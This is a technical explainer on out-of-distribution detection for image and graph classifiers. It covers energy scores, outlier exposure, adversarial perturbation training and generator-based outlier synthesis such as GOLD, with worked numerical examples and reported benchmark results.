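# Implicit Adversarial Training with Generated Outliers for Out-of-Distribution Robustness

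## What does it mean to expose a model to unfamiliar data?

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It assigns one of those classes to every picture it receives, including pictures that belong to none of them. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier assigned one of those classes to a photograph of a house number, a kind of image absent from its training data, with a confidence of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a photograph from CIFAR-10.

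Researchers call data from the same distribution as the training set in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution out-of-distribution (OOD). Training a classifier on ID data alone does not push it to be less confident on OOD data. One remedy is to add outliers to the training data and penalise the classifier for being confident on them. These outliers can be real examples or artificial ones. Implicit adversarial training is a recent method that uses artificial outliers. A generator keeps imitating the classifier's internal representations of its training data, while the classifier learns to separate the real representations from the imitations.

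The problem also arises in ordinary scientific work. *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Capalbo, Letendre and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that sort silhouettes from an underwater camera into four groups of plankton and two of debris. The networks were about 96% accurate on test images of those six classes. In new footage, however, they classified some camera artefacts and unusual debris as plankton, despite a 70% confidence threshold. The team estimates that these errors inflated the plankton counts by roughly 25%.

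### Detection and generalisation

Unfamiliar inputs come in two kinds, which a model should handle in opposite ways. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a driving system trained on sunny scenes. The system should still recognise a car in the snow. This is a covariate shift, because the input looks different but its label still applies. If deer were not among the training classes, the system should decline to classify a deer, since no available label is correct. This is called a semantic shift.

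OOD generalisation means staying accurate under the first kind of shift. OOD detection means flagging inputs from outside the training distribution. Most detection work targets the second kind of shift, as Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Data*. The survey also classifies adversarial perturbations (tiny changes computed to cause an error) as covariate shift. Detection researchers distinguish between near and far OOD data. For an animal classifier, an unseen breed is near and an industrial object is far.

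A model can detect unfamiliar data very well and still classify corrupted data poorly. Bai and colleagues trained an existing detection method, WOODS, on handwritten digits together with an unlabelled mixture of clean digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. It told clothing from digits almost perfectly, but its classification accuracy was 97.88% on clean digits and only 88.10% on corrupted ones. They attribute the drop to WOODS treating as much of the mixture as possible as unfamiliar, which draws its boundary tightly around the clean digits and leaves the corrupted ones outside. Clothing is easy to tell from digits, so the experiment is a weak test of detection, but it does show a loss of accuracy on corrupted digits.

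Papers use "robustness" to mean different things. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) uses "OOD robustness" for success at detection, while *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses it for accuracy on corrupted and newly collected versions of CIFAR-10. An older survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), associates robustness with covariate shift and reserves "detection" for new classes. When a paper claims that a method improves OOD robustness, readers therefore have to check which quantity was measured.

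### From logits to an energy score

A neural network processes an input in layers. An input's embedding is the vector that represents it in one of the hidden layers, and detection methods usually use the embedding from the next-to-last layer. The final layer converts this embedding into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the softmax confidence, which was 0.99 in the house-number case.

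With three classes, logits of (4, 0, 0) give a softmax confidence of 0.96, and logits of (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) give 0.37. But the logits (10, 6, 6) also give 0.96, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The overall height of the logits drops out, and that height tends to be greater for familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed the energy score, which keeps it:

E(x) = −log( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K) )

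Here z₁ to z_K are the logits for the K classes. Energy is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. For (4, 0, 0), the exponentials are about 54.60, 1 and 1, and the energy is −4.04. The energy is −1.50 for (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and −10.04 for (10, 6, 6). So (4, 0, 0) and (10, 6, 6) have different energies even though their softmax confidence is equal.

A detector also needs a threshold. With a threshold of −3, it accepts the input at −4.04 as familiar and rejects the one at −1.50. In practice, one uses ID data to choose a threshold at which the detector accepts a high fraction of them. The familiar photograph in the opening case had an energy of −11.19 and the house number −7.11, so any threshold between those values would separate them.

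### Measuring a detector

A single pair of images is weak evidence of how well a detector works, so researchers rely on three summary measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector rates a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input as less familiar than a random in-distribution (ID) input. It summarizes performance across all thresholds, with 50% being chance and 100% being perfect.

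FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better. Suppose a test has 100 familiar images and 200 unfamiliar ones, and the threshold is set so that 95 of the familiar images pass. If 66 of the unfamiliar images also pass, FPR95 is 33%.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how rare outliers are. Recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. A detector that flags 95 of 100 outliers and 5% of familiar inputs raises 5 false alarms among 100 familiar inputs, so its precision is 95%. Among 10,000 familiar inputs, it raises 500 false alarms and its precision drops to 16%, although it is no worse at telling outliers from familiar inputs.

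Comparing these measures across papers requires care because authors disagree on which class counts as "positive". Liu and colleagues treat ID data as positive, as in the definition of FPR95 above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD data as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. For softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, the two papers report similar AUROCs, 90.9% and 89.3%, but very different AUPRs, 97.9% and 59.2%. The test sets differ somewhat, but most of the AUPR gap must come from the choice of positive class and the ratio of outliers to familiar images.

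The energy score helps on these measures, but unevenly. Across six OOD test sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues found that replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised average AUROC by only about one point. AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2% on photographs of textures, and it also fell slightly on images of house numbers.

### Training on real outliers

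A better score cannot recover information that the network never learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane if the airplane has a feature that separates the two animals. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their embeddings lay from the training data. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance. The training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the embeddings of the two overlapped.

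Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, changes the training itself. It adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

loss = average over ID data of [ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′) ]

The first term rewards a high probability p_y for the correct class y. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier x′, and it is smallest when all K classes get equal probability. It is 2.70 for an outlier with logits (4, 0, 0) and 1.10 for one with logits (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), which is almost the minimum for three classes. The weight λ, which was 0.5 in the image experiments, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

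For CIFAR-10, the team took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the CIFAR images. Ten more passes of training with these outliers lowered FPR95, as the team defined it, from 34.9% to 9.5%. For a classifier of 200 object classes, AUROC rose from 64.9% to 92.2%. The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers, so the networks had learned to detect more than the kinds of outliers they were trained on. For example, a house-number classifier that had seen only natural images as outliers became better at detecting emojis.

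Exposing a classifier to outliers worked only with certain kinds of outliers. When they were familiar images with added noise, the classifier learned to detect only that noise. Using CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly improved a classifier for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. More varied outliers helped. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes from CIFAR-100 and 85.1% with thirty, and adding more classes beyond that barely raised it.

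Liu and colleagues kept the idea of exposure but applied the penalty to energy. Their loss, which training minimises, adds two margins to the classification term:

loss = average over ID data of [ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · ( average over ID data of [ max(0, E(x) − m_in) ]² + average over outliers of [ max(0, m_out − E(x′)) ]² )

There is no penalty for an ID input with energy below m_in or an outlier with energy above m_out. Otherwise, the penalty grows with the square of the distance to the margin. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. With these margins, an ID image with an energy of −11.19 incurs a penalty of about 139 and an outlier at −7.11 incurs about 4.5, so training lowers the first energy strongly and raises the second slightly.

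This lowered the average FPR95 on the six test sets for CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure using the same outliers. On CIFAR-100 it reached 47.6%, compared with 58.1% for outlier exposure, so the model still accepted nearly half of the test outliers as familiar data. Classification error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images stayed near 5%. All of these energy results come from a single training run per model.

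### Why replace real outliers?

The most practical reason is that suitable outliers are often unavailable. In *GOLD*, which presents a method for graph data, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) make this point about real deployments in general. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares detectors for plant diseases, including one with an extra class for outliers. It describes this design as a strong operational assumption, because someone has to know the outliers and label them before training starts.

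The other reason is that the collected outliers may not resemble the ones that turn up later. Wang and colleagues warn that a boundary fitted to the collected examples can then be in the wrong place. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that the risk is greatest for near-OOD data, where even a carefully chosen collection may miss the fine distinctions between classes. The plankton team's two debris classes prepared the networks for the debris in them, but a new species or an oddly shaped particle could still cause the same error. The emoji result shows that a mismatch can be harmless, but it isn't always, since the CIFAR-100 classifier gained nothing from CIFAR-10 images.

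Artificial outliers don't have to be collected, but whether they remove the mismatch depends on where they fall. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists common ways to make them, including noise, image corruptions and blends of two classes, and argues that these methods don't target the regions where overconfidence is most likely. A generator that has learned the distribution of the training data could in principle place its samples more precisely, just outside that data.

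### Generators and graph networks

Papers in this area often use three kinds of generative model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from real data. As the discriminator improves, it detects new flaws in the samples, which the generator then learns to correct.

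A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each input into a distribution over short codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from a code. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt input and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Decoding a random draw from that distribution then gives a new sample.

A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise added to real data in varying amounts. To generate a new sample, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. A latent diffusion model does the same with embeddings or other compressed representations instead of raw data.

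All three learn to imitate the data they train on, so a method that uses them to generate outliers must also push the samples away from that data.

Some of the work concerns graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network computes an embedding for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, and can then classify each node. Every node therefore has its own logits and energy score, and a detector can flag individual nodes as unfamiliar. An unfamiliar node also affects the embeddings of the familiar nodes around it, a complication that does not arise with separate photographs.

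## How does implicit adversarial training differ from training against perturbations?

In most of machine learning, "adversarial training" refers to a method older than GOLD that computes adversarial perturbations, tiny changes that cause errors, while the classifier is learning and trains the classifier to label the altered images correctly. This method is explicit in the sense that every alteration comes from the gradient of the model's own loss. Implicit adversarial training has no such step, so GOLD's generator produces examples that are difficult for the detector without ever receiving the detector's loss.

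### Perturbing an input within a budget

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, write the explicit method as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights are held fixed. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs.

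The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that δ may have, and size can be measured in different ways. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over many.

Training against perturbations keeps the label y fixed, which makes sense only if the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. Augustin, Meinke and Hein point out in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* that when a classifier already resists small perturbations, a large one that changes its decision tends to add real features of another class to the image, so the original label may be wrong.

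There is no simple formula for the worst perturbation of a neural network's input, so training approximates it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

x_(t+1) = Proj( x_t + α · sign( gradient of loss(x_t, y) with respect to x_t ) )

The step size is α, and Proj moves any point outside the budget to the nearest allowed point. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

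A classifier with two features can illustrate a full round. The features x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and the logits for classes A and B are z_A = 2x₁ and z_B = x₂. A training example of class A at (0.6, 0.4) has logits of 1.2 and 0.4. Softmax gives class A a probability of 0.69, so the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is (−0.62, 0.31), so lowering x₁ or raising x₂ increases the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, FGSM uses only the gradient's signs and moves the example to (0.3, 0.7). The logits become 0.6 and 0.7, so the classifier now chooses B. The probability of A drops to 0.475, and the loss rises to 0.74.

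The outer step then trains on the point (0.3, 0.7) with the label A. One gradient step on the weights, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises the probability of A at that point to 0.55, so the classifier chooses A again. The probability of A at the original point also rises, from 0.69 to 0.74.

PGD with a step size of 0.1, started at the original point, would reach (0.3, 0.7) in three steps. A fourth step would move it to (0.2, 0.8), and the projection would return it to (0.3, 0.7). The extra steps gain nothing because the signs of this classifier's gradient are the same everywhere. In a neural network the signs vary, so several small steps often reach a higher loss than one large step.

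### Perturbing outliers until they look familiar

The same search can turn an outlier into something a detector accepts. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked detectors by perturbing outliers to look familiar, as when a mailbox passes for a stop sign, and by perturbing familiar inputs to look like outliers, as when a car's detector rejects a real stop sign. They changed each pixel by at most 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

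This attack cut outlier exposure's average AUROC over six test sets from 98.5% to 25.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Chance is 50%, so the classifier mostly scored the attacked outliers as more familiar than the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

The team's remedy, ALOE, puts an inner maximum into each term of the outlier exposure loss:

loss = average over ID data of [ max over δ of −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ max over δ of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′ + δ) ]

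PGD perturbs each familiar image to make it harder to classify, and each outlier to push the classifier's output away from uniform. The classifier is still trained to assign the familiar image to its correct class and to give the outlier equal probabilities across all classes. The outliers were real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, which Hendrycks and colleagues had used.

ALOE's AUROC was 91.3% under attack and 98.3% without one. When the team perturbed only the familiar images in training, AUROC under attack was 78.4%, so perturbing the outliers accounted for a good part of the protection. The protection was still incomplete, since under attack ALOE's FPR95 was 54% and its AUROC for CIFAR-100 was only 61.2%. The main tests also used the same perturbation budget for attacks as for training, which favours the defence.

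RATIO, also from 2020, has nearly the same objective but measures perturbations with the ℓ2 norm. It allows outliers a larger budget (1.0) than familiar images (0.25 or 0.5). Augustin and colleagues tested it with a combination of four attacks and compared it with ordinary training, outlier exposure and plain adversarial training, which perturbs familiar images only. These are their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

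| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC | AUROC with attacked outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| Plain adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO, budget 0.25 for familiar images | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

RATIO matched plain adversarial training on attacked familiar images and lost less accuracy on clean ones. The authors attribute this to the perturbed outliers, which they say teach the network to ignore spurious features in familiar images too. One of their comparisons supports this explanation, since a network trained with perturbed outliers but unperturbed familiar images still classified 52.3% of attacked familiar images correctly. On CIFAR-100, though, RATIO's AUROC without an attack was 86.9%, five points below that of outlier exposure.

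ALOE and RATIO both need a collection of real outliers. In 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, replaced it with about 10,000 images from a GAN that had seen only the training data. They sampled the GAN with extra-wide noise so that its images would be less realistic, then moved each image one FGSM step towards lower energy:

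x̂ = x − ε · sign( gradient of E(x) with respect to x )

In the two-feature classifier with its original weights, an outlier at (0.1, 0.2) has two logits of 0.2 and an energy of −0.89. Raising either feature lowers the energy, so a perturbation that adds 0.3 to each moves the outlier to (0.4, 0.5) and lowers its energy to −1.35. The familiar example at (0.6, 0.4) has an energy of −1.57. The perturbation closes about two-thirds of the energy gap between the two, but training still treats the perturbed point as an outlier. That label was safe in the image experiments because the perturbed images did not come to resemble the training data.

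With the energy score on CIFAR-100, average AUROC was 84.4% for unperturbed GAN outliers and 93.7% for adversarially perturbed ones. Much of that gain did not depend on the gradient, since adding random noise to the outliers instead gave 91.1%. On CIFAR-10, random noise gave 96.6% and the adversarial step gave 96.8%. Two of the eight test sets were pure noise, which may have favoured training on noisy outliers.

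Botschen and colleagues found that PGD, a stronger search, gave consistently worse detection than the single step. They also tried perturbing familiar images towards higher energy, but gave it up because performance dropped significantly. Perturbing only the outliers reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy slightly, from 75.5% to 74.8%.

### How alternation replaces the attack

ALOE, RATIO and Adversarial Outlier Exposure all follow a gradient of the model they are training. GOLD appears at first to do something similar, because Wang and colleagues write its objective as a single min-max problem. Read literally, this objective trains the generator directly against the graph network and detector, with the generator minimising the same sum of terms that the other two maximise.

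Their algorithm instead alternates between training the generator and training the graph network and detector. The generator first trains on its imitation loss alone, learning to reproduce the network's current embeddings of the training nodes. This loss never updates the network. The network and detector then train to classify those nodes and to widen the energy gap between real and generated embeddings. The generator stays fixed during this step, so the detector's loss never updates it. The generator then trains again on the changed network's embeddings.

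Suppose the network represents each familiar node by a single number near 2. The generator learns to produce numbers near 2 as well. To tell the two groups apart, the network moves the familiar nodes to values near 3. The generated numbers, still near 2, now lie outside the familiar region and can serve as pseudo-outliers. When the generator trains again, it learns to produce numbers near 3, and the network has to separate the groups again.

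Each side makes the other's task harder only as a by-product. The generated embeddings are hard to recognise because they are good copies, and they become outliers because the familiar embeddings move away from them. The method is implicit because the separation between the embeddings follows from training on their energies. In an ordinary GAN, unlike in this method, the discriminator's loss reaches the generator.

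PGD searches for the direction in which a particular input is most vulnerable. GOLD's imitator reproduces the training embeddings as a whole, and nothing steers it towards the places where the detector is weakest, so its samples may miss a weak spot that a gradient search would find. However, GOLD does not require a limit on how large a perturbation can be before a label stops being valid.

Neither approach comes with a strong guarantee. In training against perturbations, an exact solution to the inner problem would give a loss that covers every allowed perturbation of the training data. PGD only approximates that solution, so a better attack may still succeed. For GOLD, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on two of its losses, taken together, lowers the detector's energy for familiar embeddings and raises it for generated ones. The proof does not cover real outliers, whose embeddings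 may differ from the generated ones.

| | Explicit, on familiar inputs | Explicit, on outliers | Implicit (GOLD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method generates | Altered copies of training inputs | Altered copies of real or GAN-made outliers | New embeddings, made from random noise |
| Space | Inputs, such as pixels | Inputs, such as pixels | Embeddings from the next-to-last layer |
| Limit | Fixed budget ε | Fixed budget ε | No fixed distance; imitation keeps samples near the current ID embeddings |
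| Label | Correct class of the original | Outlier, with equal probability for every class | Outlier, although the generator imitates ID data |
| Adversary | Gradient search that raises the classification loss | Gradient search that raises the outlier loss or lowers the energy | No direct attacker; imitation and separation alternate |
| Guarantee | None with PGD | None with PGD | Direction of the energy change for ID and generated embeddings only |

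### An unsettled name

The phrase "implicit adversarial" comes from GOLD, where it describes the alternating scheme. Related papers use "implicit" differently. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, by Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021), applies it to the generator. The method derives a generator from the energy of an existing classifier rather than training a separate one. It draws samples from this generator by a noisy form of gradient descent, then fine-tunes the classifier to be uncertain about those samples.

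ATD, a detector from *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), uses a GAN whose generator is trained to deceive the discriminator. The paper calls the generated samples "naturally adversarial examples to the discriminator", and ATD therefore perturbs only the in-distribution data. As in GOLD, generated outliers replace perturbed ones, but ATD's generator, unlike GOLD's, learns from the discriminator's loss. Readers who see a method in this literature described as "implicit" or "adversarial" therefore have to check which losses train the generator.

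### Does perturbation training help detection?

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that models trained to withstand perturbations handle unfamiliar data worse, except at the smallest perturbation budgets. The study compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on the ImageNet photograph collection but by different procedures. None had been trained for OOD detection. It applied 21 detection methods to each network and tested them on eight OOD datasets.

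One series of networks differed only in the ℓ2 budget of their PGD training. The detection figures are averages over all detectors and datasets, in per cent:

| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9 | 88.9 | 42.3 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 87.5 | 48.1 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 74.4 | 71.3 |

Budgets of 0.1 or less changed AUROC by about half a point at most. The largest ℓ∞ budget, 8 brightness levels per pixel, lowered AUROC to about 70.6%. According to Krumpl and colleagues, adversarial training lowers accuracy and compresses the margins between logits, which leaves less information for detectors that rely on them. In this range, performance dropped most for detectors based on softmax confidence and less for those based on distances between embeddings.

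The 2020 results are mostly consistent with this. Plain adversarial training lowered AUROC on unattacked CIFAR-10 data from 94.2% to 88.9% in the RATIO study and from 91.6% to 87.2% in the ALOE study. But with ALOE's very small perturbation budget, AUROC hardly changed on CIFAR-100 and rose slightly on traffic signs. These results all come from training on perturbed familiar inputs, which GOLD does not do, so the decline is only weak evidence about GOLD.

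Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report a case in which robustness does help. Their detector, Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), perturbs each input at test time without changing the network's weights. It takes a few gradient steps that lower the network's confidence, then uses the lowest confidence found as its score. The idea is that confidence drops further for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

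Adversarial training should strengthen this effect because it limits how far confidence can fall on familiar inputs. For instance, if the average worst-case loss is below 0.5, the average of the lowest confidences within the perturbation budget is above exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Training sets no such limit for outliers it has never covered.

The team tested PRO on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a robust one, using six OOD datasets. The starting point was GEN, a score computed from the softmax probabilities. Average FPR95 was as follows, in per cent:

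| Detector | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | 41.0 | 42.9 |
| GEN with PRO | 29.6 | 19.8 |
| KNN (distance to the nearest training embeddings) | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| MDS (distance to the class averages, adjusted for spread) | 38.1 | 66.8 |

Robustness alone did not help GEN, and it made MDS much worse. GEN benefited from robustness only when combined with PRO. On the ordinary network, the simpler KNN detector accepted fewer outliers than GEN with PRO.

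It is also unclear whether adversarial training produced the gain. Chen, Yeh and colleagues describe the robust network, LRR, as adversarially trained. But they took their robust networks from RobustBench, a benchmark that also includes networks built to withstand ordinary corruptions such as blur, and LRR may be one of those.

Even if the description is right, the result is compatible with the ImageNet study. That study did not include PRO among its 21 detectors, and MDS and KNN did worse on the robust network, which fits the study's general pattern. Krumpl and colleagues also found that the pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either one alone. Perturbation training can therefore worsen detection on average and still help a detector that measures how easily confidence falls.

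## How were generators first trained to produce outliers?

A perfectly trained GAN reproduces the distribution of its training data, so a classifier that learned to treat the GAN's samples as outliers would also learn to treat its own training data as outliers. GOLD avoids this by moving the training embeddings away from the generated samples. The first methods, from 2017, instead changed what the generator was trained to produce.

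### Why a perfect generator does not help

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, studied classifiers that have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their aim was accuracy on ordinary test images, not OOD detection. They started from an existing design in which the classifier also serves as the discriminator. It has K ordinary classes plus one for fake images, whose logit stays at 0. Training maximises the sum of three averages:

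average over labelled data of [ log P(correct class, given that x is real) ] + average over unlabelled data of [ log P(x is real) ] + average over generated data of [ log P(x is fake) ]

In earlier experiments with this design, generators that made better images often gave worse classifiers. Dai and colleagues explain why a perfect generator doesn't help the classifier. Any input would be equally likely to be real or generated, so the classifier would do best on the last two terms by giving every input a 1/2 probability of being fake. A flexible enough classifier can do that without changing how it chooses among the real classes.

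If an input has logits (4, 0, 0), subtracting 4.04 from each gives (−0.04, −4.04, −4.04), whose exponentials add up to 1. The exponential of the fake class's logit is also 1, so the probability of "fake" is 1/2, while the relative probabilities of the three real classes are unchanged. A classifier that generalises badly can therefore score as well on the full objective as one that generalises well. The same adjustment would also set the energy score to 0 for every input, so an energy-based detector could not distinguish between inputs.

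Dai and colleagues propose a complement generator instead. For each class, they take the region of embedding space where the density of that class's embeddings exceeds a threshold. These class regions must have gaps between them and all lie within a bounded convex region. A complement generator produces embeddings throughout the convex region except inside the class regions.

They prove that with such a generator, the classifier labels every point in the class regions correctly. The proof assumes that each region contains a labelled example and that generated samples fill the gaps between regions. It also assumes that the trained classifier labels every labelled example correctly, gives each unlabelled example at least one positive class logit, and gives generated samples only negative class logits.

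The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the classifier classifies an embedding in the dog region as a cat, with a cat logit of 1, and that a labelled cat has a cat logit of 3. Logits are linear in the embedding, so the cat logit is positive everywhere on the straight line between the two points. But that line crosses a gap where the generated samples have pushed every class logit to zero or below.

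*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) argues that it is unrealistic to expect a generator to fill the whole complement. It claims that a generated embedding on a line between two real ones, at least one of them labelled, is enough, and that an imperfect generator is likely to produce one.

In practice, Dai and colleagues trained the generator on three terms:

generator loss = −(entropy of the samples) + average over samples of [ log p(x) if p(x) > ε, otherwise 0 ] + ‖ average embedding of samples − average embedding of unlabelled data ‖²

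The first term rewards variety. The second penalises samples in dense parts of the data, using a separate model to estimate the density p(x). The third, called feature matching, keeps the samples near the data, but only on average.

With 1,000 labelled house numbers, feature matching alone gave an error of 6.83%. A version of the variety term reduced the error to 4.63%, and a further change to the classifier's loss reduced it to 4.25%. The density term, which most directly implements the idea of a complement, then lowered it only to 4.19%. The team suggests that the generated house numbers were already so unrealistic that they hardly needed to be pushed away from the data. The density term helped more on handwritten digits, where the average number of errors fell from 85.0 to 79.5, but results varied by about ten errors between runs.

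The theory still allows realistic samples to be useful in other settings. *Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) compares this "bad GAN" with Triple GAN, which uses good samples to improve the classifier. Dai and colleagues' result concerns samples that go into the fake class, whereas Triple GAN's generator makes samples for particular classes.

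### Training a classifier and a GAN together

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, applied a similar idea to detection. They dropped the separate density model and used the classifier's own uncertainty to steer the generator. The classifier's loss is:

classifier loss = average over ID data of [ −log p_y(x) ] + β · average over generated samples of [ KL(U ‖ p(x′)) ]

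The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output, KL(U ‖ p), equals the outlier term in outlier exposure minus the constant log K. Both terms therefore have the same effect on training, but the KL term is 0 when the classifier gives all classes equal probability.

A small experiment with two classes of points in a plane suggested where the outliers should lie. With 100 outliers spread over a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident near the training data. With 100 outliers from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the data themselves. The generator's loss therefore combines attraction to the data with a preference for places where the classifier is unsure:

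generator loss = average over random noise z of [ log(1 − D(G(z))) + β · KL(U ‖ p(G(z))) ]

Here G(z) is a generated sample, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an input is real. The first term falls as a sample looks more real. The following made-up values, with β = 1, show how the two terms can favour the edge of the data:

| Position of the sample | D | Logits | First term | KL term | Loss |
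|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the training data | 0.50 | (4, 0, 0) | −0.69 | 1.60 | 0.91 |
| At the edge | 0.40 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | −0.51 | 0.00 | −0.51 |
| Far away | 0.01 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier. Their losses overlap as follows:

| Term | Discriminator | Generator | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
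| log D on real data | Raises it | Not involved | Not involved |
| log(1 − D) on generated samples | Raises it | Lowers it | Not involved |
| KL on generated samples | Not involved | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Classification loss on real data | Not involved | Not involved | Lowers it |

The generator is trained against the discriminator, as in any GAN, but the generator and the classifier both minimize the only term they share, the KL term. The classifier lowers it by becoming less confident about the generated samples, and the generator lowers it by moving the samples to where the classifier's confidence is already low. The drawback is that the classifier has little left to learn from such samples.

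Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's objective. They train a GAN to generate samples that lie away from the training data but that the classifier is confident about. They then train the classifier to be uncertain about those samples, so in this version the generator and classifier oppose each other.

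Lee and colleagues tested their method on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for house numbers, using softmax confidence as the score. They compared it with ordinary training and with the same classifier loss applied to real outliers. The real outliers were house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 images for the house-number classifier. FPR95 was as follows, in per cent:

| Classifier | Test outliers | Ordinary | Real outliers | GAN outliers |
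|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 86.3 | Used in training | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (objects) | 86.4 | 90.1 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 86.0 | 89.5 | 60.9 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | Used in training | 9.9 |
| House numbers | TinyImageNet | 51.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| House numbers | LSUN | 53.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Classification accuracy did not fall. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the GAN outliers were more useful than house numbers, a narrow set of images that hardly resembles the test outliers, but the classifier still accepted most of the unfamiliar images. For the house-number classifier, real photographs worked slightly better than the GAN outliers.

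For each test set, Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 of its real outliers to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate, though not for training. The results therefore overstate how well the method would work on outliers not seen in advance.

### How much of the boundary do the samples cover?

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the generator finds the whole edge of the data. Lee and colleagues had shown it doing so for two-dimensional data, but their classifier had already been trained on outliers from a box around the data, so it already contained the information that the generator was supposed to discover.

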